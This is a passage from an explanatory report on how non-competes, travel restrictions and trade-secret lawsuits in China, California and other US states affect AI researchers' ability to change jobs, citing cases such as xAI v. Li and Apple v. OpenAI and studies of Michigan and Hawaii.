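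| Length and rate of compensation | Total compensation (yuan) | Salary forgone (yuan) | Net loss (yuan) | Penalty at five times compensation (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months at 30% | 360,000 | 1,200,000 | 840,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 24 months at 30% | 720,000 | 2,400,000 | 1,680,000 | 3,600,000 |
| 24 months at 50% | 1,200,000 | 2,400,000 | 1,200,000 | 6,000,000 |

The last column uses the ministry's guideline that a penalty should not normally exceed five times the total compensation, so raising the compensation also raises the maximum penalty. When the rate for a two-year restriction rises from 30 to 50 per cent, Lin receives 480,000 yuan more for obeying, but the maximum penalty for disobeying rises by 2.4 million yuan.

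If Lin had the 12-month version and joined a rival anyway, he would earn 840,000 yuan more over the year than by waiting. If the only risk were a penalty of 1.8 million yuan at the end, he would still come out ahead on average as long as the chance of having to pay it was below about 47 per cent. A rival that wanted him badly might also cover the penalty, which equals 18 months of his salary. But paying might not release him from the restriction, since the guidelines allow an employer to demand the penalty and also insist that he comply.

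Contracts can set much larger penalties. Mayer Brown (2024), another law firm, explains that no statute caps the amount, although it must be reasonable. If Lin's contract named 10 million yuan and he believed a court would enforce it, about an 8 per cent chance of having to pay would cancel out his gain. He might well decide not to join the rival even if his lawyer expected a court to reduce the sum.

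Under the guidelines, a company can also wait until an employee resigns to decide whether to activate the non-compete, and it can cancel the clause before it begins. Cancelling later costs three months' extra compensation, according to Mayer Brown, or 90,000 yuan in Lin's case. The duty to pay therefore gives companies a reason not to enforce the clause against everyone, but hardly any reason to leave it out of their contracts. An employee may not know until she resigns whether her employer will enforce it, so she could turn down an offer because of a restriction that her employer would have dropped.

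Under the guidelines, employers should first consider milder measures, including limits on who can see secrets, encryption, and a period before departure when the employee no longer has access to secrets, which would work much like garden leave. A company should also name the competitors it has in mind if it can, and should not normally forbid work across the whole country or world. The guidelines allow a wider territory if the agreement gives full reasons. This exception may matter more than the rule for developers of large language models, because their competitors are worldwide.

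### Disputes and use among junior staff

Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, describes non-competes as increasingly widespread in China and sometimes wider than the law permits. In its example, one of a set of model cases published by the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry, a security company took a former guard to arbitration after he joined another security company. The case shows that some employers have used non-competes on staff who, unlike senior technicians, have few secrets to take.

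In the same guide, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, discuss a dispute over a duty that a departing researcher could easily breach by accident. The contract required a former employee to report on his new work, and he did not. An arbitration commission treated this as a breach of the non-compete and held that he owed the penalty. The court of first instance agreed that the employer could stop paying compensation, but it examined the facts in detail and did not treat the missing reports as sufficient proof that he had broken the non-compete.

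The labour ministry's guidelines accept that employers may require such reports. Employers may also check on former staff through public information, industry contacts and tip-offs, provided they stay within the law. Courts and officials are still working out how far employers can go. In December 2025 Beijing and Shanghai published further model cases on the limits of employers' monitoring and on who can be bound, according to Llinks Law Offices (2026).

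These cases are weak evidence about AI developers in particular. Liang and colleagues do not identify the employer, and a security guard's contract is a poor guide to the terms at ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The lawyer Patrick Gu writes from his experience in practice that several companies have abused non-competes and hindered the movement of talent, but he gives no figures. Britain's government can estimate from a survey how many employees have a non-compete. For Chinese technology companies, it remains unclear how many junior engineers have signed one, how often employers activate the clauses, and how many people pay penalties without going to arbitration.

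### Permission to travel

A non-compete restricts whom a researcher works for and ends after two years at most. Limits on foreign travel can apply while she is still employed and may have no end date. Several authorities impose these limits, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Restriction | Who applies it | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over passports | Employers, possibly at officials' request | A news report |
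| Approval before foreign travel | Government agencies | Anonymous sources in news reports |
| Approval for some spouses and children | Government agencies | Anonymous sources in news reports |
| Exit ban for breaking technology rules | Commerce ministry and other departments | Published regulation |
| Exit ban on the founders of Manus | Officials reviewing the company's sale | Anonymous sources in news reports |

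Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that government agencies had begun to restrict travel by people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those the agencies consider strategically important need approval before going abroad. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the subject is sensitive. China had long placed similar limits on executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

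The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies were asking top researchers to surrender their passports, and that the practice began at DeepSeek. It cites Bloomberg, whose report describes official approval for trips, so the passport claim is less certain than the claim about approval. If the passport claim is true, it is also harder to tell company rules from state instructions, because an employer may be collecting passports at an official's request.

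The restrictions widened in September. Bloomberg reported, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now also need approval to travel, even for short trips. Those affected include founders of well-known start-ups. Bloomberg added that this was not a complete travel ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list. According to InternetUA's account of the same report, two of the sources knew that government agencies had told several specialists about the rule for families, and officials planned to lengthen the list over time.

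A researcher who is allowed to attend a conference in Singapore could in principle stay there and take a job. She is much less likely to do so if her husband and children can't leave China without approval.

### The published rules on exit bans

China's government has published one measure that directly concerns technology workers, a regulation on leaving and entering the country. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates the text. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may forbid citizens to leave if they have violated rules such as those on exporting technology in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

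The same article sets a period of six months to three years for other exit bans, such as those on people who commit crimes abroad against national security, but sets none for the technology ban. Article 6 requires the authority to tell the person in writing why she cannot leave and how to challenge the decision, but the authority may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ban that officials justify by technological security could easily fall within that exception, and a researcher might then learn of it only at the airport.

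Article 4 of this regulation applies to people who have broken a rule, whereas the approval system that Bloomberg describes reportedly applies to people because of their work. The government did not present the regulation as an AI measure. China's State Council emphasised safety warnings for travellers, application requirements and the supervision of visa agents, and the lawyers Song and Guan note that officials described the regulation's main purpose in similar terms.

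Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, doubts that the power will prove narrow. He told the news agency AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders would understand the rules only once there were cases, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University thought the rules were partly meant to send a message. They may not have been used yet. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that publishes advice on export rules, had found no implementing rules or reported use by 6 November.

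### The founders of Manus

Chinese officials kept two prominent AI founders in the country without needing the new regulation. Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, began in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and that Manus would close its Chinese operations. Chinese authorities soon said they would review the sale because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

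In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel within China. Both accounts rely on the Financial Times, which cited unnamed sources. According to Fortune, Beijing routinely stops people from leaving when they may face an investigation.

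In a one-line official statement on 27 April, the commission said that it prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and had required the parties to withdraw. The statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

The founders were still unable to leave China more than three months after the decision to block the sale. In mid-August, about five months into the travel ban, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift it now that Manus was separating from Meta, and that Xiao had told staff he intended to return to Singapore soon, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). The timing suggests that the ban helped officials ensure the sale was undone as well as investigate it. Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, bought the company back for $2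 billion, and Manus became independent again under its founders on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

The case concerned the sale of a company, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to an employee who accepted a job at Meta. But it shows that moving to Singapore gave the founders little protection once they returned to China. Other founders who have moved abroad could reasonably conclude that they should not return.

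### Effects on job moves and on safety concerns

The travel limits probably make it harder for senior researchers to join foreign companies, but no study has separated their effect from that of pay, foreign visa rules or a preference for staying in China. The limits could also lead more young people to leave. According to InternetUA's account of a September Bloomberg report, specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. A doctoral student who expects to be put on the list after her first important result has a reason to leave before she gets that result. To measure this effect, a study would need to follow people at different career stages, because counting only senior departures would make the policy look more successful than it was.

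The limits might weaken researchers' bargaining power with Chinese employers, even if they do not want to emigrate. An offer from California helps less in a salary negotiation if the employer knows that the government may refuse the researcher permission to travel. The limits do not stop researchers from moving between Chinese companies, and the court's narrower reading of non-competes should make those moves easier. China may therefore be loosening its restrictions on job changes within the country while tightening those on travel abroad.

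The effect on researchers who want to warn about dangerous AI systems has to be inferred, because the published rules on non-competes concern jobs and secrets, and the reports on travel do not mention criticism of employers or safety warnings. Still, a researcher who needs approval for each trip, and perhaps for her children's trips too, could lose it by annoying her managers or officials. She would also find it harder to move abroad before speaking out. If officials refuse trips to conferences, Chinese and foreign safety researchers will have fewer opportunities to compare findings privately, though they can still read each other's published work.

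Like non-competes, the travel limits could slow the spread of dangerous know-how. But Bloomberg describes their purpose as protecting Chinese technology and catching up with the United States. A policy with that aim would restrict researchers who could help a foreign laboratory make its models safer as much as those who could help make the models more powerful.

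## California, where non-competes are void and companies sue over trade secrets

Several leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where an ordinary non-compete has no legal force. If Ines had worked in San Francisco instead of London, she could normally have resigned on 1 March and started at a rival the next day. Her old employer could still have sued her if it believed she had taken trade secrets, and AI companies have brought several such cases since 2025.

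### What the law forbids

California's ban on non-competes dates from 1872 and is now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code. It voids any contract that stops someone from practising "a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership, so a founder who sells her AI start-up can still make a binding promise not to compete with the buyer.

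Some federal courts used to allow restrictions that left most of a person's field open. The California Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had promised that for 18 months after leaving he would not do similar work for clients he had recently served. An English court might well have found this limit reasonable, but the California court held that the promise was void however narrow it was.

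Employers kept putting non-competes in contracts even though they were void. Two more laws took effect on 1 January 2024. One lets workers sue an employer that tries to enforce a void non-compete, wherever and whenever they signed it. The other made it unlawful to include such a clause, and required employers to tell current staff, and anyone they had employed since the start of 2022, by 14 February 2024 that existing clauses were void. The notices were meant to keep workers from obeying a clause because they didn't know it was void.

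Courts outside California do not have to follow these laws. Michael Hermalyn left DraftKings, a Boston betting company, for a rival's office in Los Angeles and argued that California law freed him from his non-compete. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), a federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year. A DeepMind researcher who moved from London to San Francisco could face a similar problem, because an English judge would probably apply English law to her contract.

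### Gilson's argument about Silicon Valley

The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's rule helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. When engineers can move freely, they take what they have learned with them, and new companies can combine ideas from different places. Each employer still prefers to keep its own staff, and Massachusetts let employers use non-competes to do so. California took that option away from all employers at once, which solved the collective action problem that Britain's technology founders described in their 2026 letter.

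AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies, had earlier attributed Silicon Valley's success to its open culture. Gilson replied that the culture of changing jobs could develop because employers could not enforce non-competes. The timing of California's rule supports his argument, because the state adopted it long before it had a technology industry, and successful technology companies therefore cannot have lobbied for it.

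But the same rule applied in Fresno and Sacramento, which did not become technology centres, and Microsoft and Amazon grew up in Washington state, whose courts enforced non-competes. Silicon Valley also had Stanford University, military contracts and an early lead in microchips, while many Route 128 companies made minicomputers, which lost their market to personal computers. Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman, in *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020), conclude that differences in enforcement cannot adequately explain why the two regions diverged. They also argue that non-competes can encourage companies to invest in their employees' skills. Two regions are too few to settle how much the rule mattered, though it may well have added to Silicon Valley's other advantages.

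### What companies do instead

California employers can still require employees to keep information secret. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer describes the agreement that Elon Musk's AI company makes every employee sign. It covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, and it still applies after the job ends. Departing employees must also let xAI check their personal systems for its files. The definition is broad enough to include an embarrassing safety test as well as source code. Companies also limit access to sensitive material and follow set procedures when people leave, which specialists consider more useful than restrictive covenants, according to Hines (2026), in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*.

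Companies can also pay people to stay. A typical share grant vests over four years, so a researcher with a $4 million grant who leaves after three years gives up the unvested $1 million. California allows this, though a threat to take back vested shares raises different questions. In August 2025 OpenAI gave many of its researchers and engineers special awards that paid out over two years, The Verge reported. New staff commonly receive no shares if they leave within a year, a rule called the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut this period to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, and xAI had made a similar change in late summer, according to The Wall Street Journal. Dropping the cliff helps with recruitment but does less to keep people, since a new employee can leave after a few months with some shares. Cash already paid also gives employees no reason to stay. xAI says it arranged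 for an engineer, Xuechen Li, to sell $2.2 million of shares in July 2025 partly to keep him, but he resigned three days after the money arrived.

If neither secrecy agreements nor money works, a company can sue over trade secrets. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say these lawsuits are increasing because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual property law gives AI technology limited protection.

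### Why knowing a secret is not enough

Courts in some American states accept a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge bar someone from a job she could hardly do without using her old employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from starting work at Quaker, a rival drinks maker, for about five months. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete.

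California rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, for reasons the lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would in effect make an employment agreement a non-compete. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation, the legal term for wrongly acquiring, disclosing or using one. English judges may treat the difficulty of separating skill from secrets as a reason to enforce a non-compete, but employers in California have to accept the risk that a departing employee will disclose their secrets.

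The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 contains a similar limit. A judge may order a researcher not to use or disclose secrets, but may not bar her from taking a new job. Any conditions on that job must be based on evidence that she threatens to misuse secrets, and "not merely on the information the person knows". The order must also respect state laws that protect people's right to work in their profession. A judge could therefore tell her to return files or stay off a particular project, but could not keep her from joining a rival just because she remembers how her old employer trains its models.

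Some court orders restrict the use of information but not anyone's job. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports that a California judge barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying information they had allegedly obtained by interviewing and hiring a competitor's employee.

### xAI against Xuechen Li

xAI's lawsuit against Li shows how a case develops from the first suspicion to a court order. Li joined the company in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its language model, Grok. The account of what he did comes from xAI's complaint, and he denies wrongdoing.

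xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, having renamed and compressed them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on 28 July to join OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents. The company says it discovered the transfer on 11 August during a routine review of logs from software that detects data leaving its systems. It sent him a demand letter that day. At meetings on 14 and 15 August, with his lawyer present, Li allegedly admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken files and tried to hide it.

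On 18 August Li agreed to let experts make forensic images of his devices and accounts, which are complete copies that investigators can search for traces of what someone did with the files. But xAI says he had changed the password for the most important account on the day of the demand letter and did not supply the new one. The company sued on 28 August. According to Li's court filings, FBI agents had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before.

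On 2 September Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, which limits what a defendant may do until the court holds a fuller hearing. Lin found the evidence strong enough for the order but did not decide whether Li had stolen anything. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe (1)* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that an order was coming.

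The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and online accounts within three business days, for up to 14 days. He had to answer written questions under oath within a week and be questioned under oath by lawyers, in a deposition, within ten days. He could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information.

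This restriction comes close to the job ban that the Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids. It differs because Lin relied on evidence of copying, not on what Li knew, and because it was meant to end once the files were gone. But xAI had to confirm that they were gone, so a company that wanted to keep Li away from its competitors had some control over how long he stayed away. Lin also barred him from discussing generative AI with OpenAI's customers, a group that, read literally, included hundreds of millions of people.

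The order was due to expire on 7 October, but the court moved the next hearing to 2 December. If the restrictions continued until then, they lasted three months. Li refused to answer some of xAI's questions because prosecutors could use his answers against him. Judge Lin ruled that he had to attend the deposition but could decline individual questions for that reason. According to heise online's *AI secrets*, the lawsuit and the FBI investigation were both still open in June 2026, so the central allegation remained undecided.

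### xAI against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI employees to obtain secrets. Besides Li, xAI accused another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code. OpenAI responded that Fraiture had deleted the material before joining OpenAI, and that Li had never worked there because it had withdrawn his offer.

Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise its complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but instead points to eight employees who left at around the same time. Tishler notes that xAI's success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI, because Li never started the job and so there was no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he allegedly took.

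The revised complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she considered it routine to ask candidates about their previous work. She wrote that a different ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they asked about it.

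When deciding whether to dismiss a case this early, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Lin found that xAI had not alleged facts from which a court could reasonably infer that OpenAI had acquired or used xAI's secrets, or encouraged anyone to steal them. She did not find that Li and Fraiture were innocent, or that no secret ever reached OpenAI.

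Even with a better complaint, xAI would have struggled to prove that OpenAI used its code. Outsiders cannot tell which ideas went into training a language model, and even its developers cannot fully explain how it works. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for indirect signs, such as implausibly fast progress. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars, a judge accepted expert evidence that a rival could not have independently developed the abilities it showed ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. AI companies improve their models so often that a sudden advance would be much weaker evidence of theft.

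### Apple against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in the summer of 2026 over hardware secrets. The other defendants are io Products, a device start-up that OpenAI bought in 2025, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that the defendants used its secrets to help OpenAI enter the consumer device market. OpenAI and both men deny this. Apple asked for an injunction on 3 August, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple has also alleged that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information.

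The judge indicated he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed material and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. The judge also told OpenAI to produce some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

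OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November 2026. It claims that a man who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI took confidential information with him, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). In October, OpenAI had said that he sent more than 100 files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts, and Apple had said that its own investigation found no confidential OpenAI information.

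OpenAI also alleges that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, then obstructs their efforts to separate work and personal data in an orderly way when they leave. OpenAI claims this lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, as CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports. Apple denies the counterclaims and says its case concerns deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident.

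Apple's spokesperson said the court had already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's information, whereas the October reports describe a voluntary agreement. Both could be true if the judge made the agreement binding, but neither would be a finding of theft. The trial of Apple's claims is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

### Whether the lawsuits work like non-competes

Companies can point to at least one theft of AI secrets that a jury has confirmed. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for economic espionage and theft of AI trade secrets. He faced up to 10 years in prison for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage. A rival that obtains source code may save years of work, even if nobody can prove that it used the code. Lawsuits are also better targeted than non-competes. xAI had to produce evidence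 about Li to restrict him, while a non-compete would have bound every engineer who signed one, including the honest ones.

For the person accused, though, a lawsuit can be harsher than a non-compete. Li lost a job offer, had to give up his devices and faced questioning under oath during a criminal investigation, all before any trial. An innocent person could go through the same. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a judge make a company that sued in bad faith pay the winning defendant's legal fees, but such awards are rare. In *RJB Wholesale v. Castleberry* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California reversed one because a meritless claim did not justify fees without evidence of an improper motive.

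The formal restrictions on Li were shorter than many non-competes. They were due to last five weeks and may have lasted three months, compared with the six to 12 months that former DeepMind staff described. But the lawsuit was still open nine months after it began, and another AI company might hesitate to hire an engineer who is being sued, even if no court order prevented it.

Most people who change jobs never face such a lawsuit. OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it, and Apple has accused at least 13 of them, or about 3 per cent. If an accusation cost someone $1 million in legal fees and lost pay, a 3 per cent risk would have an expected cost of $30,000, which a large AI company could easily cover with a signing bonus. A small start-up might not be able to afford that bonus or a recruit's legal defence, so the threat of a lawsuit could favour the largest employers.

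People who took nothing should face less risk, but they can still be drawn into a lawsuit. OpenAI asked the court to remove passages of xAI's complaint that named former xAI employees whom xAI did not accuse of taking anything. When xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate further, which Lin refused, OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing it that way, but a researcher who saw her former colleagues' names in a complaint might hesitate to follow them. The 400 departures from Apple suggest that many people leave anyway, though nobody knows how many stayed because they feared a lawsuit.

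The threat of a trade-secret suit may matter most to a researcher who leaves because of a safety concern and wants to keep evidence of it. If she copies test results to a personal account, her employer's security software may flag the transfer, as xAI's software flagged Li's. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected legal violation, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal, so the immunity may not cover them.

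## The failed US ban and what studies of non-competes found

Employers in most American states, though not California, can enforce a non-compete that a judge considers reasonable. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a national competition regulator, tried to replace state rules with a nearly nationwide ban, but the ban failed in court. Because states have changed their laws at different times, economists have been able to estimate how non-competes affect job moves, pay and innovation.

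### The federal rule and its defeat

In April 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have banned almost all new non-competes, cancelled most existing ones and overridden state laws that allowed them. It would not have changed NDAs or trade secret law. NIADA's *FTC drops appeal, vacate non-compete ban*, a notice from a car dealers' association, describes an exception for senior executives who earned more than $151,164 and held "policy-making" positions. Many AI researchers earn more than that, but few set policy for a whole company, so the rule would have freed most researchers with non-competes.

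The agency estimated that about 30 million Americans, or one worker in five, had a non-compete. It predicted that a ban would raise the average worker's earnings by $524 a year and lead to between 17,000 and 29,000 more patents annually.

Ryan, a tax consultancy in Dallas, challenged the rule in federal court in Texas, and the US Chamber of Commerce joined the case. Judge Ada Brown set the rule aside on 20 August 2024, two weeks before it was due to take effect. The FTC had relied on a provision that lets it make rules to carry out its founding statute. Brown held that this provision covered the agency's own procedures and gave it no power to outlaw a type of contract. She also found that the FTC had not justified such a broad ban, which she called a "one-size-fits-all approach with no end date". Her decision left open whether Congress could pass the same ban.

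The FTC appealed, but in 2025 Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the rule as a commissioner, became its chairman. On 5 September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop the appeal, the FTC announced. Three days later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ended the case with its order in *Ryan, L.L.C. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the rule plainly illegal but wrote that non-competes "can be pernicious" and promised to take individual employers to court. The day before, the FTC had stopped Gateway Pet Memorial Services, a pet cremation company, from using non-competes, with limited exceptions. Ferguson also announced warning letters to firms in industries that use the clauses heavily. He criticised his predecessors for bringing only four non-compete cases in four years. His own approach also deals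 with one employer at a time, so an AI company outside California faces little risk from it unless the FTC targets that company.

Members of both parties have proposed bans in Congress. Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced the Workforce Mobility Act in 2018, and a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced it in 2025. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, proposed the Freedom to Compete Act in 2019. Congress had passed neither bill by February 2026. That month, *Ban Noncompete Agreements Nationwide* (2026), a policy brief from the conservative think tank American Compass, argued for a federal ban.

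### Florida and Washington move in opposite directions

Florida made non-competes much stronger in 2025. Its CHOICE Act took effect on 1 July without the governor's signature, according to Mondaq's *Florida's CHOICE Act Reshapes the Noncompete Landscape*. The act covers people who earn more than twice the average wage in the relevant county, except healthcare practitioners. *Enhanced Noncompetition Bill Becomes Law in Florida* (Adams, 2025) explains that an employer can require up to four years' notice on full salary and benefits, or a non-compete of up to four years. Employers do not have to pay anyone during the non-compete.

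The employer must tell the employee in writing that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least seven days to review the agreement. Greenberg Traurig's *Florida CHOICE Act* adds that each day of notice she spends away from work shortens the non-compete by a day, so an employer cannot impose four years of garden leave followed by a four-year non-compete. An employer would pay a researcher on $500,000 a year $2 million over four years of garden leave, but nothing under an unpaid non-compete.

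Washington state, by contrast, will ban non-competes from 30 June 2027 under a law Governor Bob Ferguson signed on 23 March 2026. The ban voids existing clauses as well as new ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington State Dramatically Expands Noncompete Ban* (2026). The state already protected employees who earned less than a set threshold, which is $126,858.83 for 2026 according to National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). The new law therefore mainly helps people who earn more, including most AI researchers. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) lists California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma as the other states with bans.

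Washington's law also prohibits employers from making a worker repay or forfeit pay or benefits because she takes lawful work elsewhere, according to Parsons Behle's *Washington State Noncompete Ban to Take Effect June 30, 2027*. A company there could no longer replace a non-compete with a threat to cancel the shares of anyone who joined a rival, which a simple ban would have allowed. The provision concerns taking other work, so it would not obviously protect someone who lost shares for criticising the company.

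### What surveys can and cannot show

Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers in 2014. Only 15 per cent said they had a non-compete, but another 30 per cent did not know. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2023) explains that the survey team reached a total of 18 per cent by estimating how many of the unsure workers had one. That total implies that only about one in ten of the unsure workers did. If half of them did, the total would be 30 per cent.

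Estimates from other surveys of the share of workers with non-competes range from 11.4 per cent in 2022 to between 28 and 47 per cent in 2019. The 2019 range comes from a survey of businesses and relies on guesses about how many staff at each one had signed. *The Effect of Noncompete Enforceability on Productivity* (Chang, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of roughly 20 per cent. Non-competes are more common in technical work. In the 2014 survey, 35 per cent of people in computing and mathematical occupations had signed one.

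Starr, Prescott and Bishara also compared the pay of people with and without non-competes. Workers who learned of the clause before they accepted the job earned almost 10 per cent more than similar workers without one, and they were more likely to receive training. Those who learned of it only after accepting had no such advantage. This supports treating late disclosure as a sign that a non-compete is predatory.

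But these comparisons can't show whether non-competes raise or lower pay. Having valuable secrets may lead a company both to pay well and to use non-competes. To isolate the effect of non-competes, economists have looked for places where the law changed while the workforce stayed the same.

### Effects on job moves

Michigan banned non-competes in 1905. It made them enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident, when legislators replaced a group of old competition laws, including the ban, with a new antitrust act. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of non-competes in more than 20 pages of legislative analysis. A lawyer who practised in Michigan at the time told them, "We backed our way into it." The accident helps researchers measure the effects of non-competes because employers had not lobbied for the change in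 response to a trend in job moves, which could otherwise have explained the results.

Marx and colleagues used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. An inventor whose next patent belonged to a different company had probably changed jobs. After Michigan began enforcing non-competes, its inventors outside the car industry were 19.8 per cent less likely to move than inventors in the comparison states. That figure comes from a 2008 draft, and a later paper by other economists gives the published figure as 15.4 per cent.

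Non-competes held back specialists most. Inventors became even less likely to move if their patents fell within a narrow range of technologies or built mainly on their employer's earlier patents. Marx and colleagues contrast a programmer who knows C++ and can work in many industries with a speech recognition scientist, whose other job offers would come mostly from competitors.

Patents record job moves imperfectly. They miss people who never patent, and anyone who changed jobs twice between two patents appears to have moved once. The computer program that matched inventors' names could also confuse two people. These errors should affect all the states about equally, so they matter less for a comparison between states than for a count of moves. A bigger uncertainty is whether Michigan would otherwise have followed the other states, as the result assumes. Job moves in Michigan levelled off,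 rather than falling, while they kept rising elsewhere.

Hawaii made the opposite change, and the workers affected were more like those at AI companies. From 1 July 2015 the state banned non-competes in new contracts at technology businesses, which it defined as companies that earn most of their income from software or information technology. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used government records covering almost all jobs from 2013 to early 2017. Before the ban, 9.1 per cent of Hawaii's technology workers left their employer each quarter.

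The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a law with the change in an unaffected group. The figures in this table are invented, but they produce the study's actual estimates.

| Group | Change in quarterly departure rate after the ban (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Technology workers in Hawaii | +1.64 |
| Technology workers in other states | +0.50 |
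| Other workers in Hawaii | +0.36 |
| Other workers in other states | +0.20 |

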